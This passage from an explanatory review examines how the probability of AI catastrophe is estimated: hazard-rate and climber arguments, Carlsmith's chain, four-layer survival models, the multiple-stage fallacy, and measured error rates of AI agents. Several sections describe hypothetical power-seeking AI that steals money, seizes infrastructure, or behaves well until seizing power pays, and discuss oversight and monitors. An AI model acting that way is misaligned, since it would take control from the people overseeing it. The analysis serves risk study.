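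The paper also warns that developers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems are safe, and that the more powerful systems may not be. Developers may also accept slightly less control in exchange for much more power. This is feedback, because a low hazard leads to decisions that raise it. If developers always make systems more powerful until the risk reaches the highest level they will tolerate, their behavior sets a floor on the hazard, not the limits of engineering. Rules or liability could then lower the floor without any new safety technique.

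The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies to the paper in December 2025. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the paper does not support its claim that extremely powerful AI systems will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Without such conflict, the hazard could be low even with imperfect oversight. Dung points to futures with many superhuman AI systems, in which those that share human goals keep the others in check. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as another way humanity could survive. They connect it with scalable oversight, in which people use trusted, weaker AI systems to control stronger ones, and would estimate its chance of success from the track record of existing techniques.

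They also write that their challenges to alignment make success less likely but do not prove that alignment will fail. Their sample estimates also give oversight some chance of success. The three considerations therefore support a weaker claim here than in the climber paper, where they have to support a premise that failure is certain.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies to the climber argument into three groups. Optimists reject Certain Failure, mitigators reject Getting Worse, and holists reject Comparison or, more broadly, the exclusive focus on the first failure.

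An optimist has to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, and according to the argument, a longer wait makes that disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, for the reasons above. They add that the possible harm may have no upper limit, in which case safety would have to become arbitrarily close to perfect.

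In the example, if the hazard starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the expected harm is about 4.9, compared with 10 for a constant hazard. The chance that no failure ever occurs is 36 percent, even though the hazard never reaches zero. These harm figures assume that the harm from a failure grows by one unit a year. If it instead grows by 20 percent a year, it grows faster than the hazard falls, and the expected harm is infinite. An optimist therefore needs to estimate how fast both the hazard and the harm change.

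Cappelen and colleagues are not convinced by the more cautious optimist's view that safety measures are worth trying even if they have only a small chance of preventing failure for good. The original example partly supports them. A measure that halves the hazard must also have more than a 50 percent chance of removing the danger completely for the expected harm to fall below 10. The threshold is lower for a measure that delays failure less, because the delay adds less expected harm. If the measure cuts the hazard only from 10 to 9 percent, a chance above 10 percent is enough.

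Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure happens, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that it can cope with a final catastrophe, because mitigation also depends on fallible people, and damage is harder to undo than to cause. Some damage, such as death, cannot be undone at all. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a rock, but smoothing them out would take extraordinary precision.

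They also argue that mitigation can make matters worse. It may delay the first failure, and even if it leaves the average delay unchanged, it may make very early and very late failures more common. This second effect is harmful only if the damage from a failure grows at an increasing rate the later it comes. For example, a failure could be certain to come in year 10, or equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15. If harm equals the year, the expected harm is 10 in both cases. If harm equals the square of the year, the expected harm is 100 in the first case and 125 in the second.

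Some measures prevent some failures and limit the damage from others. Cappelen and colleagues imagine handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber up and give her something to grab when she falls. They concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because falling from higher up may no longer be worse. In the original example, a measure that halves the hazard leaves the expected harm unchanged if it also halves the damage from each failure, and lowers the expected harm if it cuts that damage by more than half. Many proposed safeguards might work like handles. For instance, a monitor that stops an AI agent partway through a harmful task can prevent some failures and make others smaller.

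Holists say it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Some think people learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one, so a later and larger first failure could do more to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that people and institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI. This reply assumes that the climbs are alike, which holists deny. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the response that one bad fall ends all climbing. They call it somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

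*AI Survival Stories* takes the possibility more seriously. It describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Had the city been destroyed, the shock might have led to a ban. Like the climber argument, this one concludes that preventing an accident can do hidden harm. In the climber argument, delay alone causes the harm, whereas here the harm depends on how people would have responded to the accident.

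How often accidents lead to bans is an empirical question, and the record is mixed. The paper mentions the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which reactor construction in the United States slowed sharply. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given them up. Larger accidents seem more likely to lead to a ban, which gives the holist some support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend preparing to use any accidents that occur to argue for a ban. In their response to critics, they add that nothing in the proposal supports causing accidents.

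Other holists argue that the benefits of AI before a failure outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. In the example, halving the hazard adds ten years of AI use on average and ten units of harm, so the measure is worthwhile if a year of AI's benefits outweighs one unit of harm. Those benefits are included in the argument as they state it only if they are already part of the "expected state of the world" in Getting Worse.

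The remaining holist reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. The authorities can save only the village. If they do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the authorities should save the village, so making the first disaster as small as possible is not always the right goal.

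They reply that the case of AI is less clear-cut. Perhaps the destruction of the village would lead the town to protect itself. Using the story's numbers, letting the village be destroyed would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 7 percentage points. A reputation for safety might also attract money to AI and bring the final catastrophe forward. They acknowledge that the net effect is complicated to work out. In such cases, the four premises are therefore not enough to determine whether a safety measure is worthwhile.

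The story also shows how much the argument depends on the definition of failure. If a failure is an event that kills 10,000 people, the total harm depends on what people do next and on any later failures, so Getting Worse is uncertain. If a failure is human extinction, there are no later failures to consider, but it is harder to justify certainty that one will occur. It is also less clear that extinction by a more powerful system would be worse, since humanity would have gained the years in between. To avoid this last problem, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI might do something worse than killing everyone, such as torturing people forever.

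When Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne presented the paper on an online forum, one commenter said that their own proposed alignment methods were vulnerable to the criticism. Another asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. It doesn't formally, because none of its premises is that safety measures are harmful, but Certain Failure and Comparison together rule out most of the ways a measure could help. A further objection was that the paper overlooks the central safety proposal, which is to pause AI development. A pause is more like asking the climber to stay where she is than giving her chalk. A lasting pause would stop the growth in power that Comparison relies on, but if the pause only delays that growth, Comparison may still be true.

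### A perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no one can control superintelligent AI permanently. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he compares this to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers might do well with the next few models, but the systems will keep learning, changing themselves and interacting with malicious people. He adds that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance, unlike a hacked account, where the user can get a new password.

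Yampolskiy's argument combines an absorbing failure, trials that never end, and a hazard that rises as AI becomes more capable. He grants that people can "keep up for a while", but thinks that the gap in intelligence will eventually be too large, and that attackers need only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. The host says Yampolskiy puts the probability that AI will eventually destroy civilization at 99.99 percent or higher. For that probability to hold over the next hundred years, the yearly hazard would have to average about 9 percent, and the comparison with perpetual motion provides no estimate of the yearly hazard.

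The comparison is also weaker than it looks. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because the laws of physics forbid a machine from doing work indefinitely without outside energy. Safety doesn't have to sustain itself, because people can keep putting work into inspections, repairs and better methods. They may not do enough, but no known law guarantees that they will fail.

*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that develops the analogy, describes a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. It raises the worry that if only a tiny fraction of the possible modifications are safe, the machine will eventually make an unsafe one. That would follow if the machine chose its modifications at random. But the purpose of control is to make some modifications far more likely than others, so the share that are safe is a poor guide to the chance of an unsafe one. A commenter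 on the essay also objects that greater intelligence brings greater means of dealing with risks as well as greater risks, and that the same reasoning would apply to a world without AI, since humanity is itself a system that keeps learning and changing.

Yampolskiy argues for impossibility at greater length in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved from stated axioms that a thing can't be done or just that the speaker sees no way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for the first meaning and concludes that people can make AI safer but never "100% safe", which he considers not enough when the risk is existential. He also quotes a warning that calling something impossible makes a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

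Even a proof that AI can never be completely safe would not show that catastrophe is certain, unless it also showed that the hazard cannot fall quickly enough to leave a chance that catastrophe never happens. The essay on perpetual control concedes that no machine will run forever, but says that the problem resembles perpetual control more closely as the period gets longer. How closely it does so over a particular period depends on how large the hazard is during that time.

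## Models that multiply the probabilities of steps or safety layers

Many estimates of P(doom) involve no repeated trials and no hazard rate. Instead, the analyst imagines a single pass through a list of events. Disaster may require every step on the list to happen, or every layer of protection to fail. In both cases, the analyst gives each event a probability and multiplies them. For three events A, B and C, the rule is

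P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This rule is exact, and the events do not have to be independent. But each probability has to be conditional on the earlier events having happened. Suppose a burglar gets in only if a lock and an alarm both fail, and each fails one night in ten. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of a break-in is 1 percent. If both run on the same power supply and fail only in a power cut, the alarm always fails when the lock does. The second factor in the same formula then rises from 10 to 100 percent, and the chance of a break-in is 10 percent.

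### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
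| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
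| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to the steps' probabilities can move the total that far. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8 percent.

Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower product. But he adds that a very short list can hide how many things have to happen.

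Carlsmith's discussion of the fifth step describes a process with feedback. AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and people might respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. If AI improves very quickly, there is less time for such corrections. Some systems might also behave well for years after release, until seizing power seems worth the risk. The calculation reduces all of this to a single probability of 40 percent. Readers who expect faster progress than Carlsmith does can raise that number, but the model has no term for speed, so they can't use it to work out by how much.

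A chain of premises can also organize evidence without producing an estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, for example that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, but assigns them no probabilities.

### Four layers of protection

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues start from the ways humanity could survive. They use a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only if something passes through all of them. There are four layers:

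- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any systems that do have destructive goals.

"Destroying humanity" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. The paper compares the model to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves humanity. It gives several sets of estimates, in which the estimate for each layer assumes that the earlier layers have failed.

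| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of success, which makes the risk 6,561 times lower. The paper mistakenly describes this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times higher. For someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of success, the paper puts the risk at 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent.

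Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight need more than a 75 percent chance between them to keep the risk below 5 percent. This calculation shows how confident an optimist has to be, but the estimates for the layers still need separate support. Svarc accepts the multiplication but disputes the pessimism about alignment. Raising the estimate for that layer alone from 50 to 90 percent would cut the moderate optimist's P(doom) from 6.25 to 1.25 percent. Svarc points out that countries have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, whereas humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

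These figures cover a few thousand years, and the model does not specify when in that period destruction would happen. Suppose the first three layers have failed at the start, and oversight then has a 50 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. With a constant hazard, the chance that oversight fails in the first century is only 2.3 percent. With the moderate optimist's other estimates, the risk of destruction in that century is then about 0.3 percent. But if all the risk falls in the first decade, the risk in that decade is 6.25 percent, which is the P(doom) over the full period in both cases.

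### How one layer affects another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that people can easily choose the wrong numbers for it. He says the AI layers are more closely connected than the protections against Covid were. Governments closed borders, households kept their distance from sick members, and individuals washed their hands, so one group's failure did not stop the others.

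Suppose someone with no relevant information gives every layer a 50 percent chance, for a P(doom) of 6.25 percent. Grossi notes that some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI to watch other AI. If alignment has failed, those methods are unavailable. He divides the 50 percent for oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, leaving only 25 percent once alignment has failed. Oversight then fails with probability 75 percent, and the total is

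0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 percent.

This is an increase of one half, although Grossi calls it roughly 33 percent. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI, which is unavailable if the cultural plateau has failed. The 50 percent chance that oversight succeeds is now divided equally among three kinds, and only one remains available, so oversight succeeds with probability 16.7 percent and P(doom) rises to about 10.4 percent.

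The exact figures aren't reliable. Grossi assumes that aligned AI guarantees the first kind of oversight and that misaligned AI rules it out, so this oversight should be exactly as likely as alignment, at 50 percent rather than 25. The equal division is also arbitrary, and Grossi admits that the principle behind it, giving equal probabilities to possibilities one can't tell apart, is controversial. But he is right more generally that a person's estimate for oversight should usually fall when they suppose that alignment has failed, and that the 50 percent in the original calculation is correct only if it already includes that adjustment.

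Attempts to establish one layer can also weaken the next. In Grossi's example, a serious accident leads people to attempt a ban, and AI research loses its funding. Powerful AI emerges anyway, largely by improving itself, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. The AI may also treat humans as a threat because they tried to prevent its existence. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents reduced the research that might have produced safer reactors.

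Suppose, for example, that there is no technical plateau and that alignment and oversight would each have a 50 percent chance of working if nobody attempted a ban. The risk is then 25 percent. If a failed attempt lowers those chances to 40 and 30 percent, the risk rises to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. The attempt therefore reduces the total risk only if it has more than about a 40 percent chance of success. The multiplication rule can handle this, but the analyst has to separate futures in which an attempted ban failed from futures in which nobody attempted one.

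### Missing possibilities and slow dangers

The four layers may also leave out ways to survive. Dung argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the product is therefore an upper bound on the risk. His main example of an omitted way to survive is again a world where many AI systems keep one another in check.

Adding a layer for "everything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of. In Grossi's example, a catch-all layer with a 50 percent chance of success halves P(doom) from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50 percent chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39 percent instead. The result depends on how the modeler divides up the unknown possibilities.

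Dung proposes combining the survival stories with chains like Carlsmith's. A list of survival stories can omit a way to survive and so overestimate the risk, while a list of paths to disaster can omit a path and underestimate it. Together they would give a range, and if the lower bound were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Both estimates have to cover the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5 percent runs to 2070, for example, so it can't serve as the lower end of a range for the next few thousand years. The bounds also assume that the individual probabilities are right. Grossi's adjustments raise the supposed upper bound of 6.25 percent without adding any new path to disaster.

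In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. Illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter aren't the only reasons a friend might stay away, but they probably cover most of the likely ones. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people have seen many friends miss parties but have no past cases of humanity surviving extremely powerful AI to draw on.

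Vredenburgh raises a different problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Some disasters build up slowly, as a financial crisis does when connected banks gradually become more fragile. AI could similarly weaken political, economic and military systems until a fairly small shock brings them down. If so, a technical plateau might not make humanity safe, because widespread use of less powerful AI could still weaken these systems.

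Slow dangers may also build up without a warning accident that could lead to a ban. Before a financial crisis, banks in trouble can borrow from others, so the failures that would prompt stricter rules don't happen until the whole system is weak. Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring how fragile society is becoming, much as central banks test whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. She adds that a rule of avoiding serious risks may not help if decision-makers apply it to one choice at a time. If each of a hundred deployments has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, their combined risk is 9.5 percent, but no single deployment looks very dangerous.

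The authors reply that their long time frame already covers slow disasters. If weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would not count this as a technical plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the multiplication valid but makes a technical plateau less likely. Progress would have to stop before AI could cause extinction even slowly, so anyone who had considered only a sudden takeover should lower their estimate of the probability of a plateau.

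They also argue that decision-makers should account for how each year of development makes further development more likely. At some point the risk would then become high enough to justify a ban, even if it is hard to tell when. Their argument depends on this feedback between one year's choices and the next, which the four-layer calculation does not represent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often complain that long chains make almost anything look unlikely. In 2016 Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, for an overall chance of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the same method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last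 two, while prediction markets implied 74 percent.

Yudkowsky identifies several mistakes that can produce this result. People may multiply unconditional probabilities, or fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so each extra stage lowers the final probability, and a skeptic can keep lowering it by adding stages.

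Failing to update can cause a very large error. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, each of six steps independently has a 90 percent chance of happening, and in the other, each has a 10 percent chance. At the start, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6 percent. The true chance that all six happen is about 27 percent. Once the first step has happened, the 90 percent world is much more likely, so the conditional probability of the second step is 82 percent. It is 89 percent for the third step and about 90 percent for each of the others. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by the first step's 50 percent gives the correct 27 percent.

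The mistake is therefore in the estimates, not the multiplication. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, used it all the time and did well. Another thought that Kaufman had probably still adjusted his later estimates too little, because it is hard to imagine how a surprise would affect some thirty of them.

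Trump's single success also doesn't show that 2 percent was a bad forecast. A later account, *multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that a low initial probability may have been reasonable, but objects to assigning 50 percent to each remaining stage after Trump had passed four.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one occurs, and small overestimates for each route add up quickly.

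An estimate of AI risk can be too low or too high depending on whether the model lists things that must go wrong for disaster or things that must go right for survival. Carlsmith's chain and the four layers both require several things to go wrong, so cautious, middling estimates make disaster look unlikely. If instead six things have to go right for humanity to survive, and each gets a 50 percent chance, the risk of disaster is more than 98 percent. Carlsmith partly addresses this by including versions of his argument with fewer premises and with positive wording, and by trying to keep his probabilities consistent across them.

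### Distributions in place of single numbers

Another problem with these models is that each step usually gets a single number, even when people disagree widely about it. Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, proposes a fix in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. The survey assumed that someone would invent human-level AI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

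Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random. Each run drew one person's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. In 5,000 runs, about half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. The geometric mean, an average that gives more weight to low values, was 1.6 percent. Bates presents this as the best estimate of the risk.

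The results cluster near zero because a high probability at one step can't cancel a very low one at another. Four steps at 60 percent and a fifth at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that result unchanged.

But the simulation doesn't show that the overall risk is 1.6 percent. When the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, so it should stay close to 18.7 percent, and Bates confirms that it does. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The geometric mean is 7 percent, but the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, and fair betting odds would be based on the 25 percent. Bates acknowledges that readers could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and emphasizes the spread of the results more. The spread helps people decide what to investigate, because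 it shows how much they could learn by finding out whether the risk is low or high.

The draws also combine answers from different people, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. People who think alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. If so, keeping each person's answers together would raise the average and produce more extreme results. When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2 percent, somewhat above the 18.7 percent from multiplication. Among the 14 people who described themselves as experts, the direct figure was 39.1 percent and the product was 29.6 percent. These gaps might come from such correlations or from the underestimation that Yudkowsky describes, and the averages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

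This repair leaves the model static. It represents uncertainty about the probabilities, but they still don't depend on time or on anything that happens.

### Letting catastrophe or alignment come first

In a companion essay, Bates changes the structure of the model and keeps the probability of each step fixed at the survey average. The simulation draws dates for three events from the survey answers and records which happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to alignment that removes the danger.

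Respondents' median date for an AI catastrophe was in the mid-2050s, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that uses only these medians always has alignment solved after the catastrophe. But about 20 percent of respondents expected alignment first, and drawing from the full range of answers includthose cases. Doing so reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The starting figure differs from the 18.7 percent in the other essay, so only the change within this model is informative. Part of the reduction came from unrelated catastrophes happening first, so that part does not represent greater safety.

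The risk depends on whether a permanent solution arrives before catastrophe. If catastrophe has a constant hazard of 1 percent a year and the solution has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that catastrophe comes first is about one third. Without the solution, catastrophe would eventually be certain. In Bates's simulation, inventing human-level AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk because there was more time to solve alignment first. A single-pass model can't produce this effect of delay unless someone changes its probabilities by hand.

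The revised model is dynamic in a limited sense, because whether a catastrophe can still happen depends on earlier events. But it has no feedback. In the model, a near miss doesn't lead governments to fund more alignment research, and competition between companies doesn't bring the catastrophe closer. The main version also treats alignment as a single discovery that makes all later AI safe. If people instead had to win a similar race for each of five generations of AI, with an independent 6.7 percent risk each time, the total risk would be about 29 percent.

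## Whether the error rates of AI systems stay fixed

The argument for inevitable failure depends on the error rate staying above some positive number, and in simpler calculations the rate is constant. The measured error rates of AI systems vary a lot, both during a single task and from one model to the next. Some of these changes raise the risk, and others lower it.

### LeCun's argument about long outputs

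A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that the chance of a correct answer therefore falls exponentially with its length. If each token has a probability e of leading the text away from every correct answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He accepted that training could lower e, but not that it could remove the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and about every 700 if e is 0.1 percent.

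LeCun has kept to this conclusion. In a 2024 interview, he called the independence of errors a strong assumption, and the interviewer asked whether training might make the process self-correcting (discussed in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). In September 2025, he again said at a seminar that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

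Models now produce long outputs that would be very unlikely with error rates like Miranda's. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer. The model wrote about 3,500 tokens for a 24-step chain, and in one experiment it got all 24 steps right in 87 percent of runs. With e at 0.1 percent, the formula gives a success rate of about 3 percent, and e would have to be about 0.004 percent to match the result.

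Miranda points out that the algebra is correct but depends on errors being equally likely at every position, independent of each other and impossible to repair. A model that writes a wrong line and then corrects it can still reach the right answer, so e should count only the errors that the model never repairs.

Suppose a model goes off course with probability 1 percent at each step, and when off course it recovers with probability 20 percent per step. The chance of being on course then levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 percent, however long the output is. Without recovery, it would fall to 0.7 percent after 500 steps. If the model can't recover from one error in a hundred, the chance still declines exponentially, but it halves about every 7,000 steps, compared with every 69 steps without any recovery.

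### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates decline on longer software tasks. It rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

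Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

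A constant hazard implies that the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, while a constant hazard makes them about three times shorter. Ord judged that his constant-hazard curve, with one adjustable number, fitted about as well overall as METR's, with two.

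Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1). Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

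| Task length, relative to the 50 percent horizon | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With a lower k, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies 99 percent success on tasks of about ten minutes, while with k at 0.6, tasks would have to be shorter than 40 seconds for the same success rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long, so Ord considers these high-reliability horizons deeply uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all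 of them very short. This is a serious gap for risk analysis, which mostly concerns failures much rarer than one in a hundred.

Zhao objects that the falling hazard may not exist. A mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. Even a hazard that rises during every task could produce it. Ord raised the first possibility in a footnote in 2025. Running the same task several times helps distinguish these explanations, because the difficulty is the same in every run.

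Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The estimates suggested a hazard that rises on average for the five strongest models in METR's first data release, and for three of the five models in the second release that Zhao could test in the same way. But this conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, which can't be checked with METR's data.

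### How length and earlier errors raise the rate

Zhao tested that requirement directly with the arithmetic chains. The model received either a 24-step chain or a 48-step chain that began with the same 24 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs with the short chain, but in 573 of 800 with the long one. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 32 percentage points.

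The hazard also rose during the long chains. In the 48-step runs, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right 72 percent of the time. With a constant hazard, at least 51 percent of the runs would have completed all 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22 percent did. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused the largest part of the extra difficulty, although they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. Asking for the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, brought the error rate back to about that of a short chain. These results come from two open models and one artificial task, so they show that the error rate can depend on length, but not how much it does in ordinary work.

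Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

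To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Even with every earlier answer corrected, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A possible cause is that training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

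Larger models largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but they still self-conditioned, meaning they made more errors when their earlier answers contained errors. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Zhao's models also reasoned in writing but still did worse on longer chains, so written reasoning seems to protect against one cause of rising error rates but not all of them.

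Self-conditioning begins only after a first error, so it makes no difference when a single error is enough to cause a disaster, but it matters when small errors combine into a large one. Suppose a disaster requires two errors within 100 steps. If the chance of an error is always 1 percent per step, the chance of disaster is 26 percent. If the first error raises the rate to 5 percent, the chance of disaster is 54 percent.

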